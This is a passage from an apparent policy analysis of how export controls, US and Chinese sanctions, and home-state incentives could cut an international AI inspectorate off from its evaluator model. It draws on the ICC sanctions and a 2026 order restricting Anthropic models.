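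Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by negotiating with the Commerce Department. DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said the restrictions had ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The company had already committed to working with officials on standards for testing the security of AI models.

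Customers had no part in these talks, and an inspectorate would probably have none either, but it could still be affected by the result, such as the stricter filter. A provider that promised to look for security risks might also examine customers' conversations more closely. If it agreed to share more of its findings with its home state, an inspected country would have good reason to ask whether they included its secrets.

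Section 4817 and section 744.22 are still in force after the withdrawal, no court has narrowed them, and Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement with another letter. Bove's article called the outcome a "fragile truce". An inspectorate that asks a provider in this position to resist a later request should remember that the provider has a reason to stay on good terms with the department.

### The Remote Access Security Act

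The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a clearer legal basis for controlling access over the internet. It would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could require licences for remote access to controlled items, as well as for sending them abroad. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins). It was still there in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged its passage.

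The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they are not allowed to buy, but its wording is much broader. According to a congressional summary reproduced by Congress Docket, remote access means that a foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection from a different location. The inspectorate's official in Vienna would be a foreign person using a model in Virginia over the internet. If US officials counted the model as an item, the definition would cover almost everything the inspectorate did with it.

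Baker McKenzie notes that the government would first have to find that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. The government could easily make the foreign policy finding in a dispute with an international body, since almost any such dispute affects foreign policy.

Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the June order lacked authority, because Congress would not need to grant a power the department already had. The argument has some force, but one chamber's vote does not show what the 2018 Act means, and Congress often passes laws to settle a point that was merely unclear. The bill's Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, described the problem more cautiously when they introduced their version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, says the existing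 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

The bill could help an inspectorate, because member states could ask Congress to include an exception for international inspectors, like the one that already lets suppliers send equipment to the IAEA. The 26 June exemption from the June order is a modest model, since it covered the trusted partners' foreign employees as well as the organisations themselves. An inspectorate's exception would also have to cover its foreign employees, or most of its staff could not use the evaluator.

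### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

On 15 November 2026 BIS announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, effective four days later. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so an inspectorate seeking an exemption might have to persuade officials outside the Commerce Department.

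The rule concerns computing power, whatever model runs on it. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to an organisation with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

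The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 of these chips (12,000,000 / 15,840).

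An inspectorate might well need fewer chips. Suppose its evaluator has 1 trillion weights and stores each in one byte. The weights would then take up 1,000 gigabytes and fit in the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). With 758 chips, the inspectorate could run 47 copies of the evaluator at once.

The inspectorate's size matters less than where it has its headquarters and who else uses the data centre it uses. The following cases assume that the ISIA, the inspectorate in the draft treaty, runs its own copy of a model on chips advanced enough for the rule to cover.

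| Arrangement | Does the new rule require a licence for the chips? |
|---|---|
| The ISIA has its headquarters in Vienna and rents machines in an Austrian data centre with no large Chinese customers | No |
| The same data centre also provides Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold | Yes, because of the Chinese customers |
| The ISIA has its headquarters in Beijing and uses computing power above the threshold | Probably, if BIS treats an international body like a company |
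| The ISIA is based in Vienna and buys chips for its own office in Singapore | Yes, because of the destination |
| The ISIA is based in Vienna and rents machines in Singapore from a US company | No, if the chips' exporter meets the reporting conditions and the data centre has no large Chinese customers |

The two Singapore cases differ because the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the US. An inspectorate that placed its machines in one of these countries to be more independent of the US government could therefore end up renting them from an American company.

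An inspectorate in Vienna would normally fall outside the rule even if China were a member, because it would have neither its headquarters nor a parent company in China. A cautious data centre might still hesitate, because BIS expects operators to check for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries, and China's seat on the governing council might count as some control. It would be sensible to ask BIS before signing a lease.

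The neutral data centre that the UN Scientific Advisory Board has described would be harder to fit into the rule. If a Chinese company ran its models there under joint supervision, the centre would be providing it with computing power, and a large test could exceed the threshold. The centre's American chips would then need a licence from one of the parties to the agreement.

The danger for most inspectorates is indirect. A data centre can acquire a large Chinese customer long after buying its chips, and the rule then requires a licence for the change of use. Centres that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If the ISIA's landlord missed the deadline, the evaluator would keep running, but the landlord might be unable to get new chips. Morrison Foerster also notes that linked data centres count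 together, so an operator could exceed the threshold through sites in several countries. To protect itself, the ISIA could ask for a lease clause committing the operator to stay below the threshold or keep the necessary licence.

In the November rule, BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, which unquestionably cross borders, and used it to control what data centres do with them. It did not declare remote access itself to be an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the older view of cloud services without overturning it. The rule is hard to reconcile with the June letter, in which the department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Until a court or Congress settles the question, an inspectorate has to plan for the broader claim, because its provider will probably comply with it.

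The same rule finally rescinded the diffusion rule and removed 4E091, the classification for model weights. Since 19 November, an American provider has not needed a licence under that entry to send an advanced model to Vienna. But the Commerce Department can still require one by letter, as it did in June, and an inspectorate cannot read such a letter in advance. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category for items it has not yet classified permanently, and state which technical abilities make a model subject to the control. An inspectorate could then check a model against those criteria before adopting it as its evaluator.

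## Sanctions against an international body or its staff

Even if an American provider needed no export licence, it would have to cut off an inspectorate that the US government put on a sanctions list. Export controls apply to particular items, so the June order stopped two Anthropic models and left customers free to use the others. Sanctions apply to a person or body, so a listed inspectorate would lose the models of every American provider at once, along with its cloud storage and office software. Other customers would not be affected, so few Americans would have a reason to challenge the listing in the way that Legion LegalTech challenged the June order.

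On 9 October 2026 the US government put the whole International Criminal Court (ICC) on its sanctions list. The court, in The Hague, tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The government had begun by sanctioning the court's prosecutor 20 months earlier.

### How a listing reaches a software supplier

American sanctions usually rest on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict dealings with foreigners, without a vote in Congress. The president signs an executive order that sets out who can be sanctioned. For the ICC, this was Executive Order 14203 of 6 February 2025, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (Federal Register, 2025). The secretary of state decides who meets the criteria, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control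 (OFAC) adds their names to a public list. Under section 9 of the order, officials need not warn people before listing them.

Banks and large software companies use software to check their customers against the list. When an American company finds a match, it must freeze any of the listed person's property it holds and report it to OFAC. It must not provide money, goods or services to that person or for their benefit, or accept any from them. Answering an inspectorate's requests through an API would almost certainly count as a service. The ban also overrides contracts signed before the order, so a provider's promise of a year's notice would not preserve access.

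The order also applies to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. Several American AI companies serve European customers through a subsidiary in Ireland, and an inspectorate would not avoid the order by signing its contract with that subsidiary.

A company can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know that its customer was listed. For a wilful breach, the maximum fine and prison term are the same as under export controls, based on figures from DAWN (2026), an American campaign group that is suing over the order. Penalties in ordinary cases are much smaller. On the day it listed the court, OFAC announced that a freight company would pay $175,015, after helping to import a machine from a listed company and failing for six months to answer a subpoena fully (OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026)).

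The ban does not bind a foreign company with no American staff or operations, but the secretary of state can list any foreign person or company that gives a listed person "financial, material, or technological support". A German cloud company that hosted a listed inspectorate's evaluator could be listed too and lose its American suppliers. Section 6 of the order forbids evasion, so an American customer could not lend its account to the inspectorate.

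### Why suppliers often stop more than the law requires

A provider has little to gain from serving an inspectorate when a sanctions order might forbid it. Suppose the provider earns $2 million a year from the inspectorate, and its lawyers see a 1% chance that continuing will cost the company $1 billion in penalties and lost business. The expected loss is $10 million, five times the annual income. The provider would drop the inspectorate even though it could probably have continued without incurring those losses.

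The wording of the ban gives providers another reason for caution. OFAC's general guidance says that a listed person running an organisation does not by itself put the organisation under sanctions, but that companies should avoid dealings with that person, such as signing a contract with them. A provider could therefore close a listed director's account and keep serving the staff. A nervous lawyer might still ask whether a report that the staff write for the director, with the evaluator's help, is a service for the director's benefit. The provider could ask OFAC, but it might wait a long time for an answer. DAWN and another organisation asked OFAC whether their planned work was lawful, and sued in July 2026 after getting no reply.

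The Dutch investigative platform Investico and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung surveyed 100 non-profit organisations and found that at least 20 had ended or greatly reduced cooperation with the ICC (Comiteau, 2026, *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure*). The sanctions did not cover some of these organisations. One German organisation said it could not accept the risk of being sanctioned itself.

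Software companies may behave in the same way. According to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, refused new contracts with the court in September 2026, before the US had listed the court as a whole. The report relies on TASS, Russia's state news agency, and needs confirming. If it is right, an inspectorate that turned to European suppliers after a listing might find that they too were afraid of the government that had listed it.

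Suppliers also enforce the sanctions of governments other than their own. On 18 July 2025 the European Union listed Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds about 49%. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to its email, Teams accounts and data. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the licences and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of EU law. Microsoft restored the services within days.

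The lawsuit evidently helped, but Nayara is a large company in a market that matters to Microsoft, while an inspectorate would be a small customer in any market. The inspectorate would also have to consider every government that its provider can't risk offending, which for a large American company includes the EU.

### The International Criminal Court from 2025 to 2026

In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Neither Israel nor the United States belongs to the court. President Trump's sanctions order of February 2025 cited those warrants and the court's preliminary investigations of American personnel. The order's annex named only the prosecutor, Karim Khan, but the United States later added others to the list in stages.

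| Date | Whom the US listed under the order |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the prosecutor |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups |
| December 2025 | Two judges |
| August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer |
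| October 2026 | The court itself |

That brings the total before October to 17 names, 13 of them the court's own people. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) gives the same total, citing a State Department fact sheet. AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026) reported the listing of Seye, which should worry an inspectorate most. Seye is an employee who works on cases, as an inspector would, whereas judges and prosecutors hold elected office.

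**The prosecutor's email.** In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected.

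In both versions of events, Khan lost the use of a Microsoft account and the court kept its own service, but neither shows who decided this. Microsoft may have closed the account itself, or it may have told the court that the account had to be removed and let the court's staff do it. An inspectorate told to do the same could have to choose between disconnecting its own director and risking everyone else's access to the evaluator.

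Listed staff lost more than email. The French judge Nicolas Guillou could no longer use Visa, Mastercard, or basic services from Google and Amazon, according to IO+'s *Nieuwe Amerikaanse sancties ICC bedreigen Europese soevereiniteit* (2026). Others lost access to property and savings in the United States. The Associated Press reported that American employees of the court risked arrest if they went home, and that six senior officials had left because of the sanctions.

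In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. By September 2026 the court had made the change, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The court had also paid staff months in advance and found emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, which deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan called a buffer.

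The court had most of a year to change its office package, which is easier to replace than an evaluator because it needs no revalidation. The court's tools for handling evidence would be a closer comparison. In 2023 the prosecutor's office opened an evidence-submission platform that ran on Microsoft's cloud and used AI to sort the material. Less than three weeks after the order, Thorne (2025), in *Artificial Sanctions*, discussed how it might affect such tools, but nobody has published a full account of what became of them.

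When OFAC listed the whole International Criminal Court, it also issued four general licences, which are standing permissions for anyone who meets their terms. They cover "certain transactions" with the court, telecommunications and enterprise software, pensions, and some matters concerning detainees. Sources disagree about how much the listing stopped at once. DAWN concluded that everything outside these narrow licences was already forbidden, including banking and payroll. Van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, reported that the sanctions take effect on 7 April 2027, 180 days after the listing. The most likely explanation is that the licence for "certain transactions" keeps most ordinary dealings lawful until then.

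The software licence apparently has no end date. It lets American companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's enterprise software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. If so, the court left Microsoft before it had to, but leaving was still prudent because OFAC can withdraw a general licence quickly. In August 2026, OFAC suspended five licences for dealings with Iran, including academic exchanges and sports, and allowed 15 days to wind down those dealings (OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026)), a quarter of the notice Anthropic gives before it retires a model.

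At the end of November the court's 125 member states met to discuss how to delay or soften the sanctions. Diplomats expected them to choose someone to lead talks with Washington but not to agree on reforms. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reported that three listed judges are suing to overturn both their own listings and the order. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the legal historian Iva Vukušić told Comiteau that the White House still decides this policy.

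### If a government listed an inspectorate

Suppose the ISIA uses an American evaluator and finds that an American company has broken the limit on training runs. Executive Order 14203 applies only to the ICC, so the president would need a new order to sanction the ISIA or its staff, and could sign it as soon as it was drafted. The provider's response would depend on whom the order listed.

| Listed | What the provider would have to stop | What it might stop as well |
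|---|---|---|
| One inspector | That inspector's use of the model | Accounts that the inspector shares with a team |
| The director | The director's use of the model, and contracts that the director signs | The whole account, until its lawyers were satisfied |
| The whole ISIA | Everything that OFAC has not licensed | Licensed services too, if the wording left any doubt |

If the US listed only individuals, the ISIA could reduce the damage by giving each inspector a separate account and authorising several officials to sign contracts. It should do this from the start, because reorganising accounts after a listing could look like evasion.

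If the US listed the whole body, the ISIA's access to its evaluator would depend largely on the licences. A 180-day grace period, which the court seems to have had, would let the ISIA finish its open inspections and test a replacement against the old evaluator. The 1977 Act does not require a grace period, and without one the ISIA would lose its evaluator on the day of the listing. Even a licence for enterprise software might not cover an AI model reached through an API, and a cautious provider would want OFAC to confirm in writing that it did.

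The ICC order also suspends entry to the United States for people whom the secretary of state identifies as the court's employees or agents. A similar clause would keep ISIA inspectors out of American data centres, regardless of which model they brought.

The comparison is limited because the United States never joined the ICC and objects to its jurisdiction over Americans, whereas it might well be a founding member of an AI agreement. A member has other ways to resist a finding, and would break its own promises by sanctioning the inspectors. However, US membership in the United Nations did not protect Albanese, who worked for the UN as an expert. Thorne has since gone further, saying in an interview with Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, that Washington may regard the ICC as an "institutional pilot", though there is no second case yet to test that claim.

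### American licences and exemptions

OFAC already protects the work of some international organisations. In December 2022 it added general licences to many of its sanctions programmes to cover the official business of the United Nations, its agencies and other named bodies such as the Red Cross. A UN agency can therefore pay a fee to a listed ministry in order to deliver food.

An inspectorate would need a licence for its official business even while it was on good terms with Washington. If it used an American evaluator to test the model of a Chinese company on the US sanctions list, the evaluator might worry that it was serving the company. A licence would remove that worry. But these licences are designed for cases where someone else is listed, so they would not obviously help an inspectorate that was itself listed, and the ICC order exempts only the official business of the US government.

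In July 2025 OFAC wrote six licences into its ICC sanctions regulations, according to Willkie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement ICC-related EO 14203* (2025), including licences for legal services and emergency medical care (RegAlert, 2025). An inspectorate could use the legal services licence to hire an American lawyer, but neither of these two licences would give it access to a model.

A listed inspectorate could argue that the 1977 Act still allows an American developer to let it download published weights. Congress has barred presidents from using the Act to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", in any format. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Published weights resemble informational material fairly closely, since they are a finished file that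 anyone can copy.

The argument is much weaker for API access, because OFAC reads the exemption as covering only material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction, and a model generates each answer on request. No court has decided how the exemption applies to AI models, and few providers would want to be the first to test it in court.

Americans have had some success challenging the sanctions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the ICC sanctions order against two human rights advocates over their work for the ICC prosecutor. Rulings like this protect what Americans want to tell the ICC. A company selling computing services would have a harder case, and a foreign inspectorate could not easily bring one.

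### Immunities and the host country

International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits and searches, both in their host country and in other member states. In the United States, a 1945 law lets the president grant or withdraw such immunities for organisations in which the country takes part. Immunity could stop officials from seizing an inspectorate's files or prosecuting its inspectors for their work. But sanctions work by forbidding companies to sell to the inspectorate, and immunity does not oblige a company to sell.

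The host country usually promises more. The Netherlands must protect the ICC's work from interference, but its foreign ministry told Investico that it had no special responsibility as host to shield non-profit organisations from the sanctions. A host might say the same about an inspectorate's suppliers. A host agreement would be more useful if it named the services the host must keep running, such as banking, electricity and computing, and required the host to provide them itself if companies withdrew.

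### The EU blocking statute

The European Union's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign sanctions named in its annex. It also denies those sanctions any effect in European courts and lets companies recover losses the sanctions cause. The annex covers American measures on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission could add the ICC order. Slovenia asked it to in June 2025, as did Spain's prime minister in May 2026, but it had not done so when the court was listed.

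Reboul argues in *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) that the Commission should act before the American licence expires. The Commission's last extension of the annex, in 2018, took two months to come into force. On that timetable, the Commission would have to decide by early February 2027 for the protection to be in place on 7 April.

The statute would offer limited help. IO+ points out that a European bank may prefer an EU fine to losing access to the dollar system. Proving a breach is also hard, because a company can end a contract without giving a reason. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this problem in 2021, in a case between an Iranian bank and Deutsche Telekom, which had cancelled the bank's phone and internet contracts. If the evidence suggests that a company was obeying the sanctions listed in the statute, the company has to prove that it wasn't. But the court also allowed national courts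 to weigh the harm the company would suffer by keeping the contract. That harm could have been large for Deutsche Telekom, which did about half its business in the United States.

The larger gap for an evaluator is that the statute binds companies in the EU, while the people who can switch off an American model are mostly in California. The provider's Irish subsidiary would be subject to both laws and unable to obey both. An Irish court could order the subsidiary to keep serving the inspectorate, but the subsidiary could hardly run a model that its parent company had withdrawn. The statute would be more help to a European company hosting a copy of the evaluator. An inspectorate in Geneva could expect less help from the statute than one in The Hague or Vienna, because Switzerland is not in the EU.

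### If the provider is Chinese

China can also put an inspectorate on a sanctions list. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets government departments act against people and organisations that take part in what China regards as discriminatory measures against its citizens or companies. The departments can refuse visas, freeze property in China, and forbid organisations in China to deal with the target. The government's March 2025 rules include science and technology among the fields in which it can restrict dealings.

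If the ISIA reported that a Chinese laboratory had hidden a training run and other states then imposed penalties, Beijing could claim that the inspectors had helped bring about a discriminatory measure. A Chinese provider would have to stop serving anyone on the list. The law makes the departments' decisions final, so the ISIA could not appeal to a Chinese court, whereas the three ICC judges have been able to sue in the United States.

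In March 2021, before the law existed, China imposed such measures on the committee of ambassadors that prepares the EU's foreign policy, a human rights subcommittee of the European Parliament and several of the parliament's members. It lifted the measures against the parliament in 2025. The case is evidence that China is willing to sanction official bodies, but it does not show how a Chinese AI provider would respond, because no AI provider was involved.

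The law also works as a blocking statute. Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out foreign sanctions that discriminate against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets those harmed sue for damages. If the United States listed the ISIA, Article 12 would not clearly require a Chinese provider to keep serving it, because the ISIA is not Chinese. A Chinese inspector whom the US had listed personally would have a better claim. The provider might well keep serving the ISIA anyway, since American sanctions do not bind it directly, but it would then risk being listed itself and losing any American chips or cloud services it still used.

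## When a provider's home state would gain from a cutoff

A home state can cut off an inspectorate's access to its evaluator model by private request, export-control order or sanctions listing. Whether it would want to do so depends on what it expects to gain and what it would lose.

### Reasons to cut an inspectorate off

The most obvious reason is to stop a finding against itself or one of its own companies.

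A home state might also restrict access as a bargaining move, for example to win a trade concession from member states that value the inspectorate. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) casts doubt on whether such pressure works for long, because rivals adapt. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive open-weight model even though export controls limited its computing power. An inspectorate would be easier to pressure than DeepSeek, since it could not build its own model and would have to revalidate any replacement.

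Sometimes the home state may only want to protect a capability. It might sincerely fear that inspectors from a rival state would use the evaluator to plan cyberattacks.

An inspectorate can also lose access to its model by accident, through a broad order aimed at somebody else. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists three explanations that people gave for the June 2026 order to Anthropic: that the company had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications firm without White House permission, that the administration was escalating its quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of AI, and that researchers had got around the model's safeguards. None of these involves an international body, but an inspectorate using Fable 5 would have lost access to it whichever explanation was right.

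A home state may also have a reason to leave the evaluator running, because it can then watch what the evaluator does. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways for a state to exploit a network that runs through companies under its jurisdiction. The state can read what passes through the network (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, which Newman said made the data "easy pickings" for US officials after the attacks of September 2001 (interview in Krugman, 2026, *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*).

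If an evaluator's provider stored the inspectorate's requests and the provider's government could obtain them, officials could learn what the inspectors were examining and how close they were to a finding. Cutting off the inspectorate would end the officials' access to this information, so they might wait until a finding was near.

### What a cutoff costs the home state

The first cost is lost trade. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the June order with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when the leaks appeared, and watched European customers look for alternatives to American technology. The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry also counts some 46 countries that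 are putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Many of these projects must have begun before the June order, so they suggest that many governments already wanted alternatives.

When a home state cuts off foreign access to its companies' models, foreign rivals gain the business those companies lose. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that restrictions on American models push other countries towards Chinese open-weight ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The US government sometimes acts on this concern. In 2025 it relaxed controls on Nvidia chip sales to China because it expected tight controls to let Huawei take the market.

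A targeted country can also retaliate if it controls something the other country needs. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) discusses a bill in Congress to stop sales of more chipmaking machines to China, which might respond by withholding rare earths. China could do the same over an inspection, but only if it cared enough about the inspection to risk a wider dispute.

A cutoff may also damage an agreement the home state wants. Suppose the United States joined mainly to restrain China. If it cut off the inspectorate to protect an American company, inspections in China would stop too, and Beijing would have a good excuse to turn inspectors away. This could well be the most serious consequence for the home state, but only as long as it thinks the agreement is worth having.

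The commercial costs would be much smaller if the home state cut off only the inspectorate. The provider would lose one small account, and other foreign customers, such as a bank in Frankfurt, might reasonably conclude that their own access was safe.

### A condition for when a cutoff pays

These considerations fit into a simple condition for a home state that is itself under inspection. A cutoff pays if

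(1 − f) × p × G > C

Here p is the chance that the inspection would end in an adverse finding, G is what the home state would gain by stopping that finding, and C is the loss the cutoff would cause. If the inspectorate has a fallback, such as a second model it has already tested, f is the share of its work that the fallback preserves.

The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, with G = 100 throughout.

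| Situation | f | p | C | (1 − f) × p × G | Does a cutoff pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| Good fallback | 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | No |
| Good fallback, but inspectors have found strong evidence | 0.7 | 0.9 | 20 | 27 | Yes |
| Good fallback, but the order affects only the inspectorate | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |

With p = 0.5 and C = 20, the fallback must preserve at least 60% of the work to remove the incentive for a cutoff, since 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. If p rises to 0.9, it must preserve about 78%. A fallback that is good enough at the start of an inspection may therefore be too weak near the end. By then, a home state that could read the inspectorate's requests would also know that the inspection was going badly for it.

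Among other simplifications, the condition treats all work as equally important, but a fallback could preserve 70% of the work and still miss the one hidden training run that mattered. The condition also ignores how other states might react. A cutoff during an inspection looks like an admission of guilt, and they might penalise the home state on suspicion alone, which would reduce G.

The condition also treats the home state as a single decision-maker. One department might sign the order to protect a company while another dealt with the damage to the treaty, and the provider would bear most of the lost sales. The official who signs may never add up C. Nobody weighs the inspectorate's work before an accidental cutoff. The condition also doesn't cover the inspection of a rival, which the home state would usually want to continue.

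### Threats that a home state never carries out

A home state can influence an inspection without cutting off access. Inspectors who know they could lose their evaluator over a harsh finding may choose milder wording, ask for less evidence or put off a difficult case. The home state then gets some of what it wanted while giving up almost nothing.

The United Nations has faced a similar threat to its funding. In June 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed a Saudi-led military coalition from a blacklist of forces accused of killing children in war, 72 hours after the UN published it. Ban publicly acknowledged that he acted because of a threat to defund UN programmes, according to The Intercept's *U.N. Chief Admits He Removed Saudi Arabia From Child Killer List* (2016). He did not say who made the threat. Reuters had reported that it came from Riyadh (Charbonneau and Nichols, in *U.N. chief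 blasts Saudi pressure after Yemen coalition blacklisting*), but the Saudi ambassador denied putting pressure on Ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why is the UN's Ban Ki-Moon battling with Saudi Arabia?*.

Ban's defence was that children in Palestine, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen would suffer if the money stopped. The head of an inspectorate would face a similar choice if one finding put the evaluator, and therefore every other open inspection, at risk. Giving way on that finding might seem responsible.

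Officials may soften a result without any explicit threat. In 2017 the World Bank was seeking China's support for an increase in the bank's capital while preparing *Doing Business 2018*, a ranking of countries by their business rules. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had investigate, later found that senior managers had pressed staff to change the method and data in China's favour, Taiwan News reported. China rose seven places to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, one of those criticised, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings, according to *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe cites undue pressure* (2021). The bank cancelled the series.

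These cases show that officials can bend a result to protect something their organisation depends on. They don't show how often this happens, because other cases may never have become public. For example, an inspector who quietly drops a line of questioning leaves much less evidence.

The rival state has to allow for this possibility. Suppose that 20 of every 100 inspections in the home state would uncover a violation, and that fear of a cutoff leads inspectors to drop half of those findings. They would then issue 90 clean reports, and 10 of them, or one in nine, would be wrong. The rival could not tell which 10, so it would have reason to discount all 90. It might discount them even if the inspectors had never softened a finding, because it could not confirm that from outside.

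Findings against the rival would also be less credible. Its government could say that the home state had let those inspections finish because it liked the results, and this would be hard to disprove. A fallback outside the home state's control would help with both problems, because inspectors would have less to fear from a cutoff and the rival could check for itself that the inspectorate could carry on after one.

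### Delay and partial restriction

A full cutoff is visible and has a clear date, so a home state that wants to avoid blame can instead leave a licence application under review or ask the provider to hold back a new version. In September 2026, AISI went without new American models for weeks before outsiders learned that the White House had made a request. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* cites OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 as evidence that Washington can influence access without a formal prohibition.

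A slowdown can be worthwhile for the home state even when a full cutoff is not, because the home state loses less if nobody can prove that it acted deliberately. In the same illustrative units, suppose that a slowdown destroys 40% of the inspectorate's work on a case and the home state loses only 5 as a result. With p = 0.5, its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20, so the slowdown is worthwhile. If the inspectorate switches to its 70% fallback, it loses 30% of the work instead of 40%, and the home state's expected gain falls to 15. That is still more than the 5 the home state loses from a slowdown, but less than the 20 it would lose from a full cutoff.

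In practice, the inspectorate might not switch models. Its main evaluator would still be working, if slowly, and changing models in the middle of a case would give the inspected state something to dispute. Each week, waiting would seem better than switching, and the inspectorate could miss its deadline as a result.

The inspectorate's best defence against a slowdown is to make it easier to prove. It could log response times, refusals and the dates on which new versions arrived, then compare them with what the provider's other customers received. If everyone's service slowed in the same week, the provider was probably short of computing power. The provider would need a good explanation for a slowdown that affected only the inspectorate, and only while it was examining one company. Even then, the records would not show whether the provider or its government was responsible.

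### Whether fear of a "kill switch" is justified

After the June order, many Europeans concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI and might use it against them. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the order as confirming those fears. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Reiners (2026) calls those fears overblown. Reiners argues that the administration reacted hastily to a reported weakness in the model's safeguards and used export controls because it had no other tool. Reiners also argues that it could coerce allies in less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling.

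Good evidence supports this reading. The order cut off Americans as well as foreigners and lasted less than three weeks. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. If that is right, foreign users lost access because of a dispute between a government and one of its own companies. Rozenshtein also thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. According to an earlier CEPA article, the order hurt the cyber defenders it was supposed to protect.

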